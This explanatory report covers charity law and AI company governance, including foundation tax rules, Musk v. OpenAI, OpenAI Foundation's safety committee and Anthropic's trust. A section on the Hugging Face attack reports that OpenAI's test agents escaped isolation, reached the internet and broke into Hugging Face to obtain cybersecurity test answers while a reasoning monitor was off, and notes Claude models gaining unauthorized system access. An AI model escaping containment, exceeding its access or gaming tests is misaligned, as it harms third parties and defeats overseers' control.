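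If a foundation misses the deadline to sell $10 billion of extra shares, it owes 10% of their value, or $1 billion, for each tax year until the IRS formally demands or assesses the tax. If it still has the shares at that point, it owes another 200%, or $20 billion, which few boards would pay to keep them. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation can escape the 10% tax if it had a reasonable excuse and sells in time.

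The amount the foundation must sell depends on who owns the other shares.

| Who owns the other shares | Foundation can keep | Foundation must sell |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders own none | 20% | 20%, worth $10 billion |
| Insiders own 15% | 5% | 35%, worth $17.5 billion |
| Insiders own 25% | 2% | 38%, worth $19 billion |
| Insiders own none, and an outsider controls the company | 35% | 5%, worth $2.5 billion |

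In the first case, the foundation could keep the whole $20 billion if the company converted some of the foundation's shares into non-voting shares. If the company has 100 shares and the foundation holds 40, the foundation would have to give up the votes on 25. It would then have 15 of the remaining 75 votes, which is exactly 20%. The rule therefore restricts a foundation's power over a company more than the money it can make from that company.

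The gift would also triple the required payout, from about $500 million a year to $1.5 billion. If the company paid no dividends, the foundation would have to sell some of its shares in the company or spend 15% of its other investments in the first year.

Both rules push the foundation to sell its shares, but not quickly. It could vote its full 40% stake for five years, with the founder on its board, and an AI company can change a great deal in that time.

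### Choosing a different legal form

The founder could avoid most of these rules by giving the shares to a public charity, which would not be subject to the 5% payout or the 20% limit. The charity's insiders could also do business with it at a fair price, and would owe a penalty tax only if they received more than they gave.

To count as a public charity rather than a private foundation, a charity usually needs support from more than one rich donor. Under the most common test, at least a third of its support over five years must come from the public or the government, and each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. But a charity can sometimes leave a large, unexpected gift out of the calculation, and hospitals and universities don't have to pass the test.

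The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, put its stake in OpenAI's business at 26%. If it became a private foundation, it would have to sell some of its shares unless an exception applied.

A donor-advised fund would help the founder less, since Congress extended the limits on business holdings to such funds in 2006. An LLC avoids all the rules for private foundations because it is not a charity. The founder could keep the shares, the votes and the right to spend the money on personal purchases, but could deduct only what the LLC gave to charity.

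### How much Blue Cross of California owed

When a nonprofit becomes a business, the value it has built up must stay with charity. Someone has to set that value, and executives who will own shares in the new business gain if it is set low. In the 1980s, insiders bought several nonprofit health plans in California at prices that soon looked far too low.

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold about 20% of the shares to investors in 1993. It argued that it owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and owned the rest. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state regulator pressed Blue Cross to hand over the full value. When the conversion was complete in 1996, two new health foundations received cash and shares worth about $3 billion.

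WellPoint's shares already traded on the stock market, so the regulator did not have to rely on Blue Cross's estimate. Taking part of the payment in shares also protects a charity against a price that is too low. Suppose a nonprofit sells its business for $1 billion, and five years later the business is worth $5 billion. The nonprofit would get none of the increase if it had taken only cash, but if it had taken half the price in shares, they would now be worth $2.5 billion.

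Other states handled conversions differently. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner stopped CareFirst, another Blue Cross insurer, from converting and selling itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion, partly because he thought the price was too low. In New York, the legislature decided how to use the proceeds from Empire Blue Cross's conversion. A 2002 law gave the state 95%, largely to raise health workers' pay, and left 5% for a new health foundation. Consumer groups sued and lost.

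These cases are a good precedent for valuing a nonprofit's stake in an AI company, but they are less useful on safety. California's new foundations could use WellPoint's money to pay for clinics and research, but they did not run WellPoint. Paying a charity the full price for a dangerous AI company does not make the company safer.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. He had given OpenAI about $38 million through donor-advised funds and another nonprofit. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

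In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial because it was unclear whether a trust existed. If one did, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, said a donor without a contract has no more control than a parent has over whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit, and he and his Delaware counterpart negotiated with OpenAI separately.

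OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue, because the donor-advised funds had owned the money before OpenAI received it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in the January 2026 order. The funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's advice, and she thought that barring such donors from suing would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement. Her decision could matter to other donors, though it is only one trial judge's reading of California law. Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was still to be decided at trial.

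Fortune (2026) reports that Musk began with 26 claims but had two left after he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. In 2018, after reading about OpenAI's commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The judge thought this and other evidence strong enough for a jury to consider.

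In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the company's for-profit structure to be undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not go past the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, as AP reported.

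Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the problem or should have. He sued in August 2024. OpenAI pointed out that it had created its for-profit company in 2019 and that Altman had sent him a draft of the terms in 2018. Musk replied that he had not understood the extent of the changes until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The January order gives him some support, because the court found no evidence that Altman had told him about the details of the profit cap or about the transfer of almost all of OpenAI's intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

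OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict "substantive", while Musk's lawyer called the time limit "technical". The verdict addressed what Musk knew, or should have known, by 2021. But the court never decided whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether its leaders had enriched themselves unfairly.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He would probably struggle to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal to depend on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. Swift (2026) reports that a second phase of the case could consider Musk's antitrust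 claims, but those are about competition.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have had little proof, since Greg Brockman's private notes came out only because of the later lawsuit. By the time the change was obvious, it was too late to sue. Such limits are still justified, because memories fade and investors need legal certainty. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, so the attorney general's decision not to sue matters more.

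Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest, because his company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. California's courts had this sort of lawsuit in mind when they restricted who could sue. But few people without his money and motives could have fought such a case. Murray and Andhov conclude that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

### Harmful decisions that the law allows

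Even a perfect enforcer could only hold a charity to its purpose, and founders often make the purpose very broad. Queen of Angels had to run a hospital, but OpenAI's founding purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". A board could plausibly claim to be serving that purpose whether it released a powerful model or withheld it, and whether it raced its rivals or helped them.

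The law places some limits on harmful charity. A charity can't have an illegal purpose, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Bob Jones University could lose its tax exemption for racial discrimination, which violated established public policy. But these limits would not have stopped the Eugenics Record Office, since many states had made sterilization their public policy and the Supreme Court had allowed it.

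Suppose the shipowner had put her fortune into a private foundation for fighting malaria. She would owe a tax for self-dealing if she sold the foundation a laboratory, even at half price. But the foundation would owe no penalty under these rules for releasing her gene drive without asking the three countries, because fighting malaria is its purpose.

She could change this by writing into the founding documents that the foundation must never release a gene drive without the consent of every affected government. An attorney general could then go to court to stop a release, but only if they learned of it before the mosquitoes were released.

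## A charity in control of an AI company: OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's present structure relies on written conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce in court. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both attorneys general reviewed the restructuring. In October 2025, after more than a year, they agreed not to object in return for about twenty commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would choose the company's directors and could overrule them on safety, but it would no longer run the business itself.

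### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms. Delaware secured nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Foundation holds special shares, called Class N stock, in OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it dismiss them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares with the right to vote for directors. The Foundation has these powers for as long as it keeps the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

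On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, including lobbying, they can balance the two, as directors of any other public benefit corporation can.

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. A contract must also give the committee the right to approve what the company does about safety and security. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring.

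The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. That gives the attorney general time to go to court, but he has no veto. Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers of the company must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. By late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

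### Stronger than the proposal, weaker than before

Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee and nonprofit lawyers, had campaigned against the restructuring. The table draws on the comparison in the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before October 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; approves decisions on safety and security |
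| Mission comes before profit | Always | Never | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus rights to more shares if the price rises at least tenfold in 15 years |

The group still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the proposal. The nonprofit may also have lost less than the table suggests, because its full control had already proved fragile when its board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

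California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more enthusiastic. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". But Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

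The mission's wording is vague. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that all the leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, which no charity controls, say they will benefit humanity. But Delaware's attorney general interprets OpenAI's mission as including safe development, and her office regards her as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, meaning everyone. Hardly any individual could sue over a mission to benefit all of humanity, and her role partly solves that problem.

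### How the committee should stop a dangerous release

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that could help an amateur shut down a power grid, and plans to release it next month. The table lists the steps that should stop the release.

| What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Company staff test the model and notice the danger | The tests miss it, or staff in a hurry play it down |
| The warning reaches the committee | Nobody passes it on |
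| The committee considers only the mission and orders a halt | Part-time members lack the time or expertise to challenge the company |
| The company obeys | It argues that the decision isn't about safety or security |
| If it refuses, the Foundation replaces its directors | Most of the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves |
| If the Foundation does nothing, an attorney general goes to court | The attorney general finds out after the release |

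The first two steps depend entirely on the company. Kolter's right to see what its directors see is useful only if somebody has told the directors. The attorneys general depend on the company too, since it must notify them of sales and changes to its structure, but not of new models.

The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution from September 2024 that define it. Releasing a model is plainly a safety matter, and a contract to supply the Pentagon might be one too. Critics have asked whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract that OpenAI signed.

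A court could settle such a dispute, but probably not within a month. If the company released the model in the meantime, it could later remove the model from its own servers, but could not undo what people had already done with it.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain's second assessment, published that September, he said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not resisted.

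So the committee is more than a formality, but how much more is hard to tell because nobody has disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. A company that accepts a two-week delay might still resist one that would let a rival overtake it.

The same assessment found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this as a sign that he had forgotten the nonprofit's job of overseeing the company. That may be unfair, since the question was about research, and the committee can oversee safety research without doing any.

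The lack of staff is harder to excuse, because the Foundation has the power to get the committee more help. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation employees and technology free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Overlapping boards may explain why the Foundation hasn't pressed harder. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, says that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. At the Foundation they owe a duty to humanity, while at the company they owe a duty, on most questions, to both humanity and shareholders. The memorandum requires yearly training on keeping these duties separate. Shared directors know more about the company than outsiders would because they attend its meetings, but they also help make the decisions that the Foundation is supposed to check.

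Altman is the only director who works for the company, so most of the directors are independent in the narrow sense. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Under the memorandum, the company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's judgement.

### Paul Christiano joins the board

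On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the AI researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop a standard method of training language models using people's ratings of their answers. He later founded a research centre that studies whether AI systems might endanger the people who make them.

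In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these as rough personal estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could check themselves.

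*OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may be a public relations move. It was the minimum in number, but in 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with expertise in the committee's work, and few people would be better qualified. Few would also be less likely to reassure customers, which makes a public relations motive less plausible. Two directors can't outvote nine on the full board, but they have more influence on the committee, which can halt a release on its own authority. The full board could reduce that authority, but only after notifying California's attorney general.

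### What outsiders can check

Not For Private Gain went through the twenty commitments one by one in September 2026, just before Christiano's appointment.

| Its verdict | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

The three items in the last row were the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the company's support for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The eight in the second row are at least as informative about the arrangement. For instance, the group had no evidence either way on whether OpenAI was holding its meetings with the attorneys general, so it presumed that OpenAI was.

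The annual report should help with this. The company had not published one by September, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has until the end of the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a similar complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

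### The attack on Hugging Face

The structure's main test came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. The agents got around restrictions meant to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California later filed. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets.

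OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Not For Private Gain's account, which relies largely on OpenAI's own reports, gives these dates:

- *May 12:* agents that should have been isolated began communicating.
- *June 27:* staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them.
- *July 4:* the agents crashed an internal server.
- *July 7:* after a repair, OpenAI resumed the tests.
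- *July 16:* Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI had not yet realized that its own agents were responsible.
- *July 21:* OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that a system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running during these tests.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was no use here because one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, and could have demanded stricter controls or an end to the tests. But nobody has said publicly whether it knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relays a TechCrunch report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano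 joined.

Not For Private Gain questions whether OpenAI put its mission first in this episode, as it had promised. The evidence that it broke this promise is incomplete. The promise binds directors, but the decisions of June 27 and July 7 seem to have been made by people below them. If no director heard about the warnings, the board could not have weighed them against profit. Failing to inform them would still be a failure of oversight, because directors who must decide on safety need a reliable way to hear about danger.

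Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain accepts this, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. The comparison weakens the case that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it gives no reason to think that control by a charity made OpenAI's testing safer than its rivals'.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. In August it announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

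The slowdown was short, at least for the most important project. OpenAI announced the slowdown on August 18 and restarted its largest training run on August 28. In early September it released a model called Astra. It had provisionally judged Astra's cyberattack abilities to be critical, the highest level in its safety rules. The rules called for stopping further development at that level, and OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August. It had also promised to update the rules, which dated from April 2025 and described no safeguards for a model at that level.

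The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved this one. It may have had good reasons, since OpenAI had added safeguards by then. But the attorneys general had kept the committee under the Foundation for decisions like this, and the public doesn't know how it was made or who, if anyone, objected.

OpenAI went further in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays. If the committee sees their work early, the organizations could make up for some of the staff it lacks. But OpenAI and each organization agree on what it will study, so the work may not cover what the committee would choose.

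### What the states allege

In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and urged it to stop such tests until it could show they were safe (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama subpoenaed the company for information later that month. Both states that had approved the restructuring then took action.

In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served a subpoena. A subpoena is not an accusation of breaking the law. Delaware's attorney general oversees the Foundation's directors, so her office is well placed to ask what the committee knew and when.

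California issued a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, later admitted to his office that there had been more than 80, and refused to give investigators the details. No court has ruled on these allegations.

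If the last allegation is true, the regular meetings in the memorandum have not worked as intended, because OpenAI had promised to use them to give Bonta's office timely information. However, an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had been open about the incident and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

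Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. A court might instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. A million violations by each defendant would cost $5 billion, though the orders would probably still matter more than the money.

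The defendants are the company and the Foundation, and the complaint calls them both "OpenAI". Suing both fits the memorandum, under which the Foundation shares responsibility for safety, but a charity could then have to pay penalties with money meant for the public. The lawsuit uses California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply equally to companies that no charity controls, so it may not settle whether the Foundation's directors did their duty.

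The complaint also quotes a warning about irreversible loss of control, which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement about joining the Foundation's board. One of the Foundation's directors and the state suing it seem to agree on how serious the danger is.

### What a stock-market flotation could change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The sale could happen in 2027 or sooner, but it would not automatically end the Foundation's control. New shareholders could not vote on appointing directors unless the Foundation agreed, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's consent.

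Shareholders can already dismiss directors, however, by a two-thirds vote. If everyone votes and the Foundation, which holds 26% of the shares, opposes a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share issues or the Foundation's own sales reduced its stake to 10%, the required support would fall to about 74%. Shareholders can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. A hostile takeover of the board would therefore be very hard, but shareholders could dismiss individual directors who delayed a profitable model.

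A daily share price could influence the Foundation's directors even without such threats. A 10% fall in the price after the committee halted a release would cost the Foundation about $20 billion on paper. The memorandum forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, and the Foundation is a shareholder. But a director could sincerely believe that $20 billion for curing diseases would do more for humanity than a month's delay.

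Not For Private Gain raises a similar worry about the Foundation's rights to extra shares, because they pay off only if the share price rises at least tenfold in 15 years, or about 17% a year. A three-month delay is only a sixtieth of that period, so the rights give the committee little reason to rush any single model. They give it a stronger reason to oppose a lasting slowdown of the whole industry, which Christiano thinks might be necessary.

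A flotation would also have benefits. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so the public might learn more about OpenAI's safety problems than it has from the Foundation. The Foundation could also sell ordinary shares to pay for grants, which would make it less dependent on OpenAI's share price. It could still appoint the company's directors if it kept the Class N stock.

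## Trusts and foundations that appoint company boards

The OpenAI Foundation could lose billions of dollars by delaying a product, because it owns part of the company it controls. OpenAI's rival Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict of interest by letting people who own none of its shares choose most of its directors. Danish foundations have controlled big companies for much longer, and in 2025 the richest of them forced out most of the board of a company it controls.

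### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a purpose trust, whose trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named people. The trust owns a special share, called Class T, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Under the original plan, they would choose one of the company's five directors at first and three later. Since February 2026 they have had the right to choose four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

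Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before the company went public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
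| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters, including who fills the three board seats that don't belong to the trust. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was planning the founders' new extra votes because outside investment had left them with small stakes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2%. According to Zinner, the final prospectus confirms the 50.1%.

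Extra votes for founders are common in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's founders have to cast their Class F votes together. If most of them can't agree, those votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share never expires, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

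Anthropic's trust has five trustees at full membership. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. The existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly through advice and their choice of directors.

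The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force in early October: handing a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can't veto such a decision, but notice gives them time to persuade or replace their directors.

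### Who could overrule the trust

Critics feared that investors could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if it ever cost them money. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the 2024 charter, found that the trust's protections looked like a real attempt to make it independent.

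Reports have put the threshold for removing the trust at 85% of shareholders' votes, but this is unconfirmed, and the registration statement's opening summary of the share classes doesn't mention it. In the charter from early October, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to abolish the trust was probably in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

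If the 85% rule does exist and counts votes in the same way as the general vote, outside investors could abolish the trust only with the founders' help, because the ordinary shares together have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders have the other 50.1% and would need another 34.9 percentage points to abolish the trust, or about 70% of the ordinary votes. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the flotation, but their shares have no votes. Buyers of those shares would usually gain votes, but the ordinary shares' total would still be 49.9%.

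A smaller coalition could deny the trust a board majority. According to a TechCrunch report summarized in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice of director for one of the trust's four seats, or their dismissal of that director if they do not allege misconduct. The committee can then put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without this check.

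If the committee and the employees rejected the trustees' candidate, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders' votes, at least until the trustees found somebody acceptable. Under the early October charter, the chief executive, Amodei, who is one of the founders, normally broke ties. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

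The employees might well side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But many also own shares, and OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. An employee vote is a reasonable check on five trustees who choose their own successors, but it is much less reassuring as a check on the company, because the employees could get rich from the product in dispute.

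The trust has also gone without its majority because of a vacancy. Jay Kreps, a director it had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. For at least five months, the trust's appointees made up three of the board's six directors.

### Trustees with no shares

The best argument for the trust is that its members can say no without losing money. Each Anthropic co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, each co-founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing. The trustees could protect directors who voted for the delay, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives those directors some legal protection.

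The trustees do have something to lose, however. According to Weinberg and Pau, they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and need their colleagues' votes each year to stay on. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, had become a trustee. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been independent as a trustee, but if trustees can take senior jobs at the company, those who hope for one have a reason to be agreeable.

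Anthropic says the trustees also choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", which may favour people the company likes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. By October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former head of the US central bank and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

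Experts in other fields can still ask good questions if they know what to ask about. The trustees often attend board meetings, but most of what they hear comes from the company. The two known examples of decisions that require notice involve transfers, not accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A trustee would need to hear about warning signs before such an incident, and the charter may not guarantee that.

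It is also unclear whether the trustees would use their power against the company's wishes. They have appointed several directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment Anthropic welcomed. That welcome doesn't show what would happen if the trustees chose someone the company's managers feared. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the lack of open conflict means that the directors are doing their job well, that managers avoid decisions the trustees would oppose, or that the trustees are too timid.

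If the trustees neglect their duties, few people can take them to court. The clearest right to enforce the trust agreement belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, and these are the people the trust is supposed to restrain. The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. Two attorneys general watch over OpenAI's Foundation, but none has promised to do the same for this trust.

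### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Many economists expected companies without profit-seeking owners to be badly run, because the people in charge would not get richer by overseeing the company carefully. Denmark is a good place to test this because more than a thousand foundations there own businesses, and some control very large companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk.

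A foundation of this kind has no owners, and the founder can't take the shares back. Its board appoints or elects the company's directors, as any controlling shareholder would. A public authority supervises the foundation and has to approve changes to its charter. Most of these foundations exist both to look after the company and to give money to causes such as scientific research. American foundations seldom control companies in this way because US tax law usually requires them to sell large holdings.

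Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues found that these companies borrowed less than other Danish companies, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often say that such companies are six times as likely to last forty years. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse financially than others, although theory predicted that they would.

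The difference in survival probably exaggerates what the foundations achieve, because founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded. Suppose half of all companies fail in their first ten years, and founders only donate older ones. Foundation-owned companies would then be twice as likely as companies in general to reach age 40, even if the foundations had no effect on survival. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't fully measure whatever made a founder confident enough to create a foundation.

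A company's long survival is also a poor measure of public benefit. Carlsberg's foundation supports science with money from beer, and another Danish foundation, Augustinus, has long had a large stake in a tobacco company. The research is some evidence that disinterested owners won't ruin a business, but it doesn't show that they would stop a profitable business from doing harm.

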